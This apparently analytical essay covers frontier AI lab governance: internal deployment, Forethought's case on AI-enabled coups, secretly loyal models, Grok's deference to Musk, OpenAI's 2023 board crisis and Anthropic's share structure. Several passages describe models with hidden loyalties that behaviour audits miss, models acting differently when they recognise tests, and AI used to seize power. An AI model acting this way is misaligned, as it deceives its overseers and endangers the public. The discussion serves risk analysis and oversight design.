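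A chief executive who approves whatever AI agents recommend still has legal control but has lost most of the practical control, perhaps without noticing. Trustworthy commanders then help only if they still have the time and understanding to disagree with the agents.

### Keeping the best models inside

A lab that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell may be tempted to use it only internally. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Some insiders thought the safety problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

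Keeping a powerful model inside the company protects against some risks, because criminals can't trick a model they can't reach and a lab can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers. But the model still gets privileged access and still works on its successors, and outside researchers lose the chance to find its faults.

In the invented table from earlier, outsiders left 5% of bad public releases and 30% of bad internal decisions uncorrected. All else equal, making a decision privately instead of publicly multiplies its expected harm by six. To offset this, secrecy would have to make a mistake six times less likely or less severe. That is quite possible if the main danger is that strangers will misuse the model, but it seems unlikely if the main danger is that the model may be scheming.

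Labs also have a commercial motive for keeping models internal. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that labs would hold back their best systems to get ahead in research. A lab that did this would look the same to outsiders as one that kept a model internal for safety.

### Procedure and engineering instead of trust

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the character of a lab's leaders matters much. Airlines rely on checklists, inspections and competent engineers more than on the virtue of their chief executives. The failures of 2026 were largely failures of containment and monitoring, and most of the remedies have been technical: stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a faster stop button. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The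 long-term goal is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Much of this is right. A kind and thoughtful board would not have noticed the July agents any sooner, and a lab with excellent leaders and poor monitoring is dangerous. If a society had to choose between slightly wiser executives and much better monitoring at every lab, it should probably choose the monitoring.

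But an airline can't rewrite the rules on engine inspections when an inspection becomes inconvenient. The leaders of a frontier lab write their own safety framework, pay for the monitors, appoint the advisers, judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can go ahead anyway. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

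Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an advisory group spots 80% of unsafe deployments. Careful leaders who follow its advice nine times in ten would stop 72% of all unsafe deployments, while reckless leaders who follow it three times in ten would stop 24%. If technical progress raises the group's detection rate to 95%, the careful leaders would stop about 86% and the reckless ones about 29%. The gain is about 14 percentage points for the careful lab and less than 5 for the reckless one, because reckless leaders ignore most of the extra warnings.

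Binding procedures would change this, because reckless leaders could no longer ignore the warnings. To be binding, the procedures would need a group that leaders cannot overrule or replace at will, rules that leaders cannot amend alone, and an outsider with enough access to notice a breach. No leading lab's internal process clearly has all three. Until one does, good procedures will depend partly on good leaders. OpenAI, for example, lost time in a race when it paused in August and September, and it was up to its own leaders whether to accept the delay.

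## Insiders using a lab's AI to take power

A lab's leaders may be careless, hurried or mistaken about their own models, and they may also want power for themselves. A power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to gain power they have no legitimate claim to. Someone inside a lab could attempt one even if the lab never planned a pivotal act.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for taking this risk seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy institute Forethought. They argued that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

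### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with its rule.

A plotter doesn't need most of the army, though. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest to shape what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. The plotters take the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and wait to see whether anyone contradicts them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest can't tell what their comrades think. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are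 loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Plots can also leak. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person a plot needs has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people would then stay secret about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 60% for one that needs ten and 86% for one that needs three.

AI could replace the soldiers, officials and lab staff whose cooperation a leader needs. Whoever sets up the machines that do these jobs decides whose orders they follow. A soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes relatives, but a machine would not have that reason to refuse. If such machines did most of the work of an army, a ministry or a lab, the leader would no longer have to win anyone over, and strikes would be much less effective.

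### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought derives three risk factors from this. One is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, which could come about without any plot. For example, a lab might train an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but the managers only want faster work, and they successfully argue that limits would hurt productivity. The lab then has a workforce that will carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal.

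An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. In the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have intentionally given the model this loyalty. The actor it serves could be a foreign state, but Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI projects, especially once AI does most of a lab's research and few people are watching. Because each generation of models helps build the next, a hidden loyalty could spread from a lab's internal systems to the ones it sells to an army.

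The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everybody had AI that was superhuman at strategy, hacking and weapons design, people could use it to stop one another from taking power. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer leading labs, and the first lab to automate its research may increase its lead over the rest. Inside the lab, fewer people will need the best models once AI does the research, but a chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, perhaps on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. Employees would find this hard to refuse.

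The factors also reinforce one another. A chief executive with sole access to a superhuman AI researcher could use it to give models loyalties that outside auditors lack the skill to find. A president with a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get the army to accept AI that obeys the president.

Yudkowsky's 2017 list describes a closed group that holds the code, keeps its ideas secret and doesn't have to obey its board. Such a group is well protected against thieves and foolish directors, but it also has exclusive access to the AI, which its members could use to take power. Forethought agrees that a lab shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research, but wants several independent bodies to oversee them.

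### Routes to a coup

Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Forethought expects AI to make the familiar kinds easier and to add some new ones:

| Route | What the plotter needs | Who is well placed to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to take over | Armed systems that put one person's orders above the law | A head of state or senior officer |
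| Using a secret loyalty | Armed systems with a loyalty that the army's tests missed | A leader of an AI lab |
| Hacking military AI | Much stronger cyber capabilities than the defenders have | Anyone with exclusive access to them |
| Building a secret force | AI that can design and make weapons with hardly any human workers | An official who controls procurement, or the head of a dominant lab |
| Removing checks on power bit by bit | Better strategy, propaganda and surveillance than opponents can match | A head of state |

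Insiders can't stage a coup by ordering, subverting or hacking military AI until an army has deployed it widely. Building a secret force doesn't depend on that deployment, but it requires extremely advanced AI and robots. Taking power gradually requires the least new technology. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

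A lab's leader might be able to take power without overthrowing anyone. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which a fictional chief executive comes to hold the real power while an elected president stays in office. Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first. Their scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody else can reliably check those goals, that one company has a large lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. They admit that the first two assumptions are in tension, since a developer who can't check a model's goals will struggle to know that it has the right ones.

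Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup needs perhaps two unlikely steps, each with a chance of around 40%, which gives 16%. He wondered whether his figure should be higher, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. These are informed guesses, and there is no track record of similar events to test them against.

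They are still large enough to matter. In the earlier formula, a successful power grab has a high severity and almost no chance of outside correction. If its severity is 80 out of 100 and nobody can reverse it, the AI Futures Project's lowest guess gives an expected harm of 1.6, about half the table's figure for fifty internal decisions. The highest gives 16, which is more than the table's figure for a pivotal act. (The guesses cover every lab together, though, while the table was for one.)

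### What models could do by late 2026

Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. It also assumes that AI can do physical work, including through robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged that no such AI existed in April 2025.

By late 2026 models had come much closer in some of these fields than in others. They were probably closest in cyber offence, as Astra's "Critical" rating and the labs' cryptographic discoveries suggest.

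AI research isn't on that list, but it could speed up progress in everything that is. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to take people out of the loop entirely between 2027 and 2028. They also estimate that people already review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. A plotter whose work goes mostly unread needs fewer people to keep quiet, which makes a leak less likely.

There is less evidence on persuasion. Davidson recalled two studies that found AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans, but he didn't remember their details. Filan thought one of them, which had tested AI on a Reddit forum, would probably never be published because the researchers had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can quickly check answers, whereas a political plan may take years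 to succeed or fail.

Military robots are much further behind. Frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, but armies still depend on human soldiers. In 2026, a lab leader could therefore get superb hacking and advice from a perfectly loyal model, but could not use it to replace an army.

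It isn't clear that such a model could exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme persistently on someone's behalf. That may already be changing. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

Forethought wants protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They may be needed well before an army buys weapons that an AI model helped design, because the model could already be disloyal when it works on the design.

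### Grok and its owner's opinions

Researchers have trained openly available models to have simple secret loyalties, and audits that looked only at the models' behaviour missed these loyalties. Nobody has shown that a lab has done this to a product. The nearest public case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

xAI released its Grok 4 model late on Wednesday, 9 July 2025. By Friday, users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, paid $22.50 for a month's access and reproduced this at the first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described, he asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject.

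xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had built it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the details.

If that account is right, Grok had no secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because nobody had intended one, and anyone could see the searches. But a widely used model had still been deferring to one man on political questions, and its users learned this from each other before xAI told them. A model that had absorbed the same opinions in training might have given the same answers without any visible searches.

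An incident two months earlier is better evidence about the chain of command. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions that xAI gives Grok on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the chatbot then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that somebody had got around its review process for such changes and promised new checks on employees. It had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

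On xAI's own account, then, somebody had twice in about three months changed without permission what a major chatbot told the public. The company did not say what had happened to those responsible. Outsiders had no way to check whether a junior employee had acted alone or somebody senior had approved the change, and a lab that wanted to hide an executive's interference could issue the same statement. (There is no evidence that xAI did so.)

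People noticed both the "white genocide" replies and the searches for Musk's views within days, which is somewhat reassuring, but both were crude. A model that slightly favoured its owner on a hundred subjects would be harder to catch, and the number of cases that have gone unnoticed is unknown.

Musk has been open about wanting Grok to have a particular outlook. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) described his efforts to set it against what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this. Customers who dislike Grok's politics can use another chatbot, but they can't avoid a loyalty they don't know about.

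### Rivals, armies and untrustworthy AI

If the head of one lab attempted a power grab while two other labs had models nearly as good, those labs could use their AI to find the plot and help the government defend itself. Davidson largely accepts this. He thinks even two independent labs would provide much of the protection, because each could audit the other's models, and an army could let one lab's AI control a robot while the other lab's AI had the power to shut it down.

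Forethought replies that the rivals may not stay close. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI companies as expecting that, once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could become a "durable lead in AI itself". When progress is fast, a lead of even a few months may be very large. Rivals also have to know that something is wrong, and they can't examine a model that never leaves the company. The objection is strong while several labs are close together, as they were in late 2026, but it would be much weaker if one of them pulled far ahead.

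States also hold far more force than companies. The United States has soldiers, courts and prisons, and it can cut off a lab's customers, as Anthropic found in February. Weapons manufacturers have long had the means to hurt governments, but Davidson knew of none that had staged a coup at home. He explained that manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and that an army buys from many manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer might end up responsible for most of those weapons.

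That is possible, but Davidson himself raised a good objection. A future army will have hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors, rather than identical robots running one lab's chatbot. Those contractors may review the designs, and security staff will already be looking for Chinese spies. A lab leader would need to control enough of these systems without anyone noticing, which Davidson thought might be impossible. This is probably the best reason for optimism about the case where a company acts against an alert government.

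Filan offered another. If a chief executive's model can hide its loyalty from everyone else, how does the chief executive know it isn't deceiving them too? He imagined a lab leader who is 95% sure the model is loyal. That leader already has a comfortable life, so a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI should deter them. The AI Futures Project agrees that a loyal AI and one that is only using its master would look basically identical from outside, and that a plotter might have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead.

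Davidson wasn't persuaded. He argued that a lab may have much better private tests than outside auditors, and that deliberately training a model to be loyal should become possible before a model can deceive its developer unaided. He added that a company that has released the model has already accepted some risk. But he conceded one of Filan's points, that a plotter would have to push the AI into the army and the economy faster than otherwise, which makes any hidden fault more dangerous.

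In 2026, someone plotting a coup would have had poor grounds for trusting a lab's AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. That uncertainty would deter a cautious person, but cautious people are less likely to attempt a coup. A plotter who wrongly trusts the model also endangers everyone else, because the coup may still succeed and leave the AI in charge. The deterrent would also weaken as alignment improved and executives had better reasons to trust their models.

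### Telling a power grab from a pivotal act

As Christiano's argument about hard power implies, a lab able to carry out a pivotal act could probably also seize power. Both would require AI far ahead of everyone else's, the means to overcome resistance, and commanders willing to act without asking permission.

In Bensinger's version, the people who carry out a pivotal act want to leave humanity free to decide what comes next, whereas someone who grabs power wants to rule, or at least to get their way.

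A pivotal act and a coup differ less in their claim to legitimacy than they first seem to. Nobody would have voted for a lab to melt the world's GPUs, so the lab would plead necessity, as coup leaders do. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers take over because they are convinced the civilian government will do irreparable damage to national security. If a legislature authorised a pivotal act beforehand, the lab would have a much better claim, but it would no longer be acting alone.

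Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two groups apart in advance. Both would keep their best models secret, restrict access, gather computing power and recruit loyal staff, and say they were doing it for safety. Outsiders could use these signs to judge what a lab could do, but would learn very little about its intentions.

Only something that a sincere group would accept much more readily than a usurper can separate them. Say that a lab is clearly preparing some drastic action, and outsiders think there is a 10% chance that its leaders mean to keep power. They ask the lab to give a court the ability to shut its system down afterwards. Sincere leaders would agree 60% of the time, and usurpers 10% of the time, in the hope of cheating later. If the lab agrees, the chance that it is run by usurpers falls to about 2%. If it refuses, the chance rises only to 20%, because many sincere leaders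 would share Yudkowsky's fear of outside interference and refuse too. (The figures are invented.)

A lab's leaders may not know their own intentions. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario sincerely wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control. He fears that a panicking government will ruin everything, so he secures the AI's loyalty first and puts off deciding whether and how to use it. Until he decides, he has no plan that an outsider could discover.

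The commanders' sincerity would also have to last. Someone who meant to hold a veto for five years might come to feel, in the fifth, that the world wasn't ready for it to end. Whether anyone can make the commanders give up the veto matters more to the people living under it than what the commanders first intended.

### Binding the people at the top

Most of Forethought's remedies would be routine precautions if they applied only to junior employees. They have to work against senior executives as well:

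- No one should be able to use a model without safeguards except through a system that logs what they do, or with the approval of several people. A lab could also avoid making such models at all.
- Different human teams should control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all of it.
- More than one person should review all the code that goes into a model.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internals and training data and ideally to records of how the lab made it.
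- A team of testers should try to get past all of this under realistic conditions.

Forethought also wants labs to tell employees, officials and legislators from all major parties what their models can do, and to share the models' strategic abilities widely. The AI Futures Project adds that ideally no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from the intelligence agencies practice breaking into labs. This is sensible, but it would also teach those agencies in detail how to break in.

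An executive who can order these measures can often cancel them. Forethought replies that some are hard for one party to undo alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, for example, and people who have been given a say will resist losing it. Forethought also suggests that many would-be usurpers would try only if an easy chance arose. That seems plausible, though nobody has much evidence. If it is true, the best time to bind a lab's leaders is before any of them has such a chance, while they may still worry more about a rival's ambitions than about limits on their own. OpenAI's founders worried about one another's ambitions in 2017, when they quarrelled over who would control the company.

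Restrictions also slow a lab down. Forethought accepts that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risks. In an emergency, such as a model escaping or a foreign attack on the power grid, a chief executive who has to find three colleagues before doing anything could act too late.

Good design can remove much of this problem. Suppose that each of three people can be reached within an hour 90% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would prevent action within the hour 27% of the time, but requiring only two would prevent it less than 3% of the time and still stop a lone plotter. Because the urgent step in most emergencies is to stop something, a lab could also let any one of them shut a model down and require two only to expand its access, remove its safeguards or turn off the logs.

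The objection still applies when the urgent step is using a powerful model, for example to repair thousands of systems during a cyberattack. It is strongest for people who expect the world to need a pivotal act, because rules that stop a usurper from acting alone would also stop the commander they prefer.

### Presidents and generals

Forethought is as worried about heads of state and military officials as about lab leaders. Davidson thinks a president has an easier task in one respect. A lab's chief executive with a secretly loyal model would have to hide that loyalty for years, and someone might discover it long afterwards with a new test. A president could argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because soldiers do. Davidson thinks this goes against the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text would forbid it.

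The main reasons for optimism about lab leaders are also weaker here. The state has more force than a lab, but the president already runs the state. Rival labs can't load their own software onto the army's robots. An untrustworthy model would still be dangerous, but a president who believed the suppliers' assurances might not worry about it.

A well-led lab could refuse to supply systems that put one person's orders above the law, though OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests that one refusal may achieve little. A government could also merge the labs into a single national project and choose its head. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because there would be no comparable project to audit it. Davidson would prefer several regulated projects, but he acknowledged that a carefully designed single project might still be safer than the present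 arrangement, in which very little constrains the labs.

Better command at American labs would do even less for people in countries that are already autocratic. Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk because their leaders already have so much power. He expects that refusing to sell them AI would only delay the problem until China could supply its own.

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should get their AI from several independent developers. A lab's leaders can argue for such rules and write them into their contracts, but only governments can apply them to an entire army.

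## Board crises and disputes over who controls a lab

A rule that binds a lab's chief executive needs somebody who can enforce it. At OpenAI, that was the board of directors, which used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five days later he had his job back and most of the directors were leaving.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. Donations soon proved too small, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of that company, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the directors had no apparent obligation except to the mission of building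 AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. Every investor had been warned to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, helped run the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. If a dismissal required a majority of the six, and Altman and Brockman would have opposed it, the other four all had to agree.

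At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that the board had removed him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The only reason it gave publicly was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Press reports suggested other reasons. Some directors apparently thought he was commercialising products too fast, and he had reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

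Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the board announced it. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

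On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the livestreaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then said that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. If he had opposed it on Thursday, the board would probably not have had a majority for it.

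The board gave in on Wednesday, and Altman returned as chief executive, though he didn't regain his board seat until the following March. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer.

### Why the board's power failed

Kwon accused the directors of violating their legal duties, but no court had to decide whether he was right. The directors lost because almost nobody was willing to carry out their decisions. A lab's board depends on its engineers staying, just as a dictator depends on the obedience of soldiers.

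Microsoft's offer made the engineers' threat credible. They could have moved there together and kept their colleagues and their project, which they would have lost by resigning one by one. Many also owned part of OpenAI's business, so a long fight would have cost them money. Their letter is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about Altman's candour. Some may have thought the board had a point and still preferred Altman's return to OpenAI's collapse.

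The offer also took away the board's last resort. A director who thinks a project is dangerous may be willing to end it by letting the company collapse, which is one way to understand the remark about destroying the company. But a collapse in 2023 would have moved much of the project to Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority. Yudkowsky's "adequate" level has the same weakness. Technical leaders can erase the disks, but people who have built a model can usually build it again for another employer.

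The directors made mistakes that a better board might avoid. They gave their largest investor no time to prepare, chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman, and offered the staff a reason too vague to weigh against their own experience of him. More preparation might have changed the result. But a board that must first win over the staff and the main investor can't act as quickly as an emergency would require.

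### What the trial of Musk's suit revealed

Much of what the public knows about the dismissal came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and asked a federal court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026 in Oakland, California.

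AP reported that Toner and McCauley testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Asked whether he was an honest person, Altman first answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes.

Murati's testimony is the most interesting, because she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. She apparently doubted his candour but still wanted him back, so the staff's near-unanimous support for him in 2023 doesn't show that the board invented its complaint. All this evidence came out in a rival's lawsuit, from former colleagues, two of whom had lost a fight with Altman, but it fits the reason the board gave at the time.

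On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely, without ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. The court was not asked to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

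A board's oversight depends on the chief executive's candour. OpenAI's board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Directors can reverse a decision about an internal model only if they know about it, and they mostly know what the chief executive tells them. A board that can't believe its chief executive therefore has a safety problem, even if no dangerous model exists yet. This is probably the best defence of Sam Altman's dismissal, but the directors never made it effectively in public.

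### The founders' quarrel of 2017

The dispute over who should control OpenAI began long before 2023. The founders argued about it at length in emails from 2017 that came out in Musk's litigation, some of which OpenAI also published. They had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the post of chief executive.

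In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of about twelve people, or about sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. He wanted members who understood technology, knew at least the basics of AI and had sensible morals. Two months later, Yudkowsky set out fairly similar requirements for a board, in a document that used Musk as its example of someone who should have no power over an AGI project.

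Sutskever replied on 20 September for himself and Brockman. He objected that the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, and that the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to Musk, despite what he said. All of them feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship, so Sutskever argued that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the chief executive title was so important to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered the same day that he had had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

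Nobody in this exchange defended permanent rule by one person, but they disagreed about whether they could rely on Musk's promise to give up control later. The same problem arises with a commander who intends to hold a veto over AGI for only a few years. Sutskever didn't think a promise was enough, and six years later he voted to remove Altman.

No founder won the argument, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit. When it took investors in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of the business. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the resulting structure was the best OpenAI could do under its constraints, and that people never judged it the best one possible.

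### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

After the crisis, OpenAI tried to make its structure more conventional. Its December 2024 plan would have made the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and announced a different arrangement on 28 October 2025.

The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, started with 26% of it, against Microsoft's 27%. The foundation's powers go well beyond its stake:

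- It appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the foundation then picks the replacements.
- It can veto a change in the company's public benefit and certain major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

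The company's charter goes further than the general law by requiring directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. They face no liability for doing so. In 2023 the directors had to defend putting the mission first in the face of angry investors, and their successors could cite the charter in the same situation.

Who sits on the foundation's board matters as much as the board's formal powers. The foundation began with eight directors, including Altman, and all but one of them also sat on the company's board. If the foundation decides by simple majority, any five directors can choose the company's whole board, but they would mostly be choosing themselves. One exception is the chair of the safety committee, who is not allowed to sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board.

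Fried and Reiter don't expect these directors to repeat the 2023 confrontation soon, partly because OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently. For now, they worry more that the directors will do too little. Over decades the directors will change, and the risk of another confrontation will probably grow. The restructuring also didn't fix the board's most important weakness in 2023, its dependence on staff who could quit. If 90% of the staff threatened to leave tomorrow, the foundation would have a stronger legal position than the old board had, but it would be left with just as few engineers.

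### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is meant to consist of five outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised on the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would at first elect one of the company's five directors, and eventually three.

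The founders added a second centre of control when they prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it in November. There are five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted. Three of them decide who controls the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the amended prospectus:

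- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. With it, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.
- Class A shares are the ones that the public can buy. Each has one vote, and together they have the other 49.9%.

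Strategic partners and employees hold the remaining two classes, which give them few votes or none.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported from a draft of the filing that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. In that draft, the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, who chairs the board. If trustees and directors also decide by simple majority, these rules determine the fewest people who can settle each kind of vote.

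| Decision | Who votes | Fewest who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing four of the seven directors | Trustees | 3 of 5 |
| Electing the other three directors | Founder LLC and Class A shareholders | 4 of 7 founders |
| General shareholder proposals | Founder LLC and Class A shareholders | 4 of 7 founders |
| Ordinary board decisions, including dismissal of the chief executive | Directors | 4 of 7 directors |

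Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Anthropic's founders if they vote together. Four of them can decide a vote even if the other three and every public shareholder disagree. In February 2026 each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company, so those four would own only about 7% of it between them. UA.News, citing CNBC, reports in *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* that the founders' voting rights don't depend on their economic stake and can't be diluted, so new share sales won't weaken their control.

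The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the company "cause" for removal. A majority is still four with six members, but three with five or four members, and two with three. The arrangement begins to wind down only when two or fewer founders or successors remain. The Amodeis, who are brother and sister, now need two allies to direct 50.1% of the votes, but would need none if they and one other founder were the last three.

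The Straits Times contrasts the recent share sale at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. SpaceX's sale concentrated power in Musk. Requiring a majority of the seven protects against one person's sudden change of mind, but it protects less well against a mistake they all share, since they have stayed together for more than five years and hold similar views about AI.

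### What the trust can and cannot do

Three trustees could remove four directors and elect four others, who could then dismiss Amodei. The founders' 50.1% would not help him, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors. On paper, the trust has the final say over who runs Anthropic, if the trustees are willing to use this power.

But it can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. Nor does it manage the company day to day. It has nothing like the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, so if the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. That could take too long if the release were due the next morning. Before the share sale, the trust was entitled to only five days' notice of certain major transactions.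 (Fried and Reiter's paper is inconsistent about whether it could veto a change in Anthropic's public benefit: the text denies it, but a summary table lists such a veto.)

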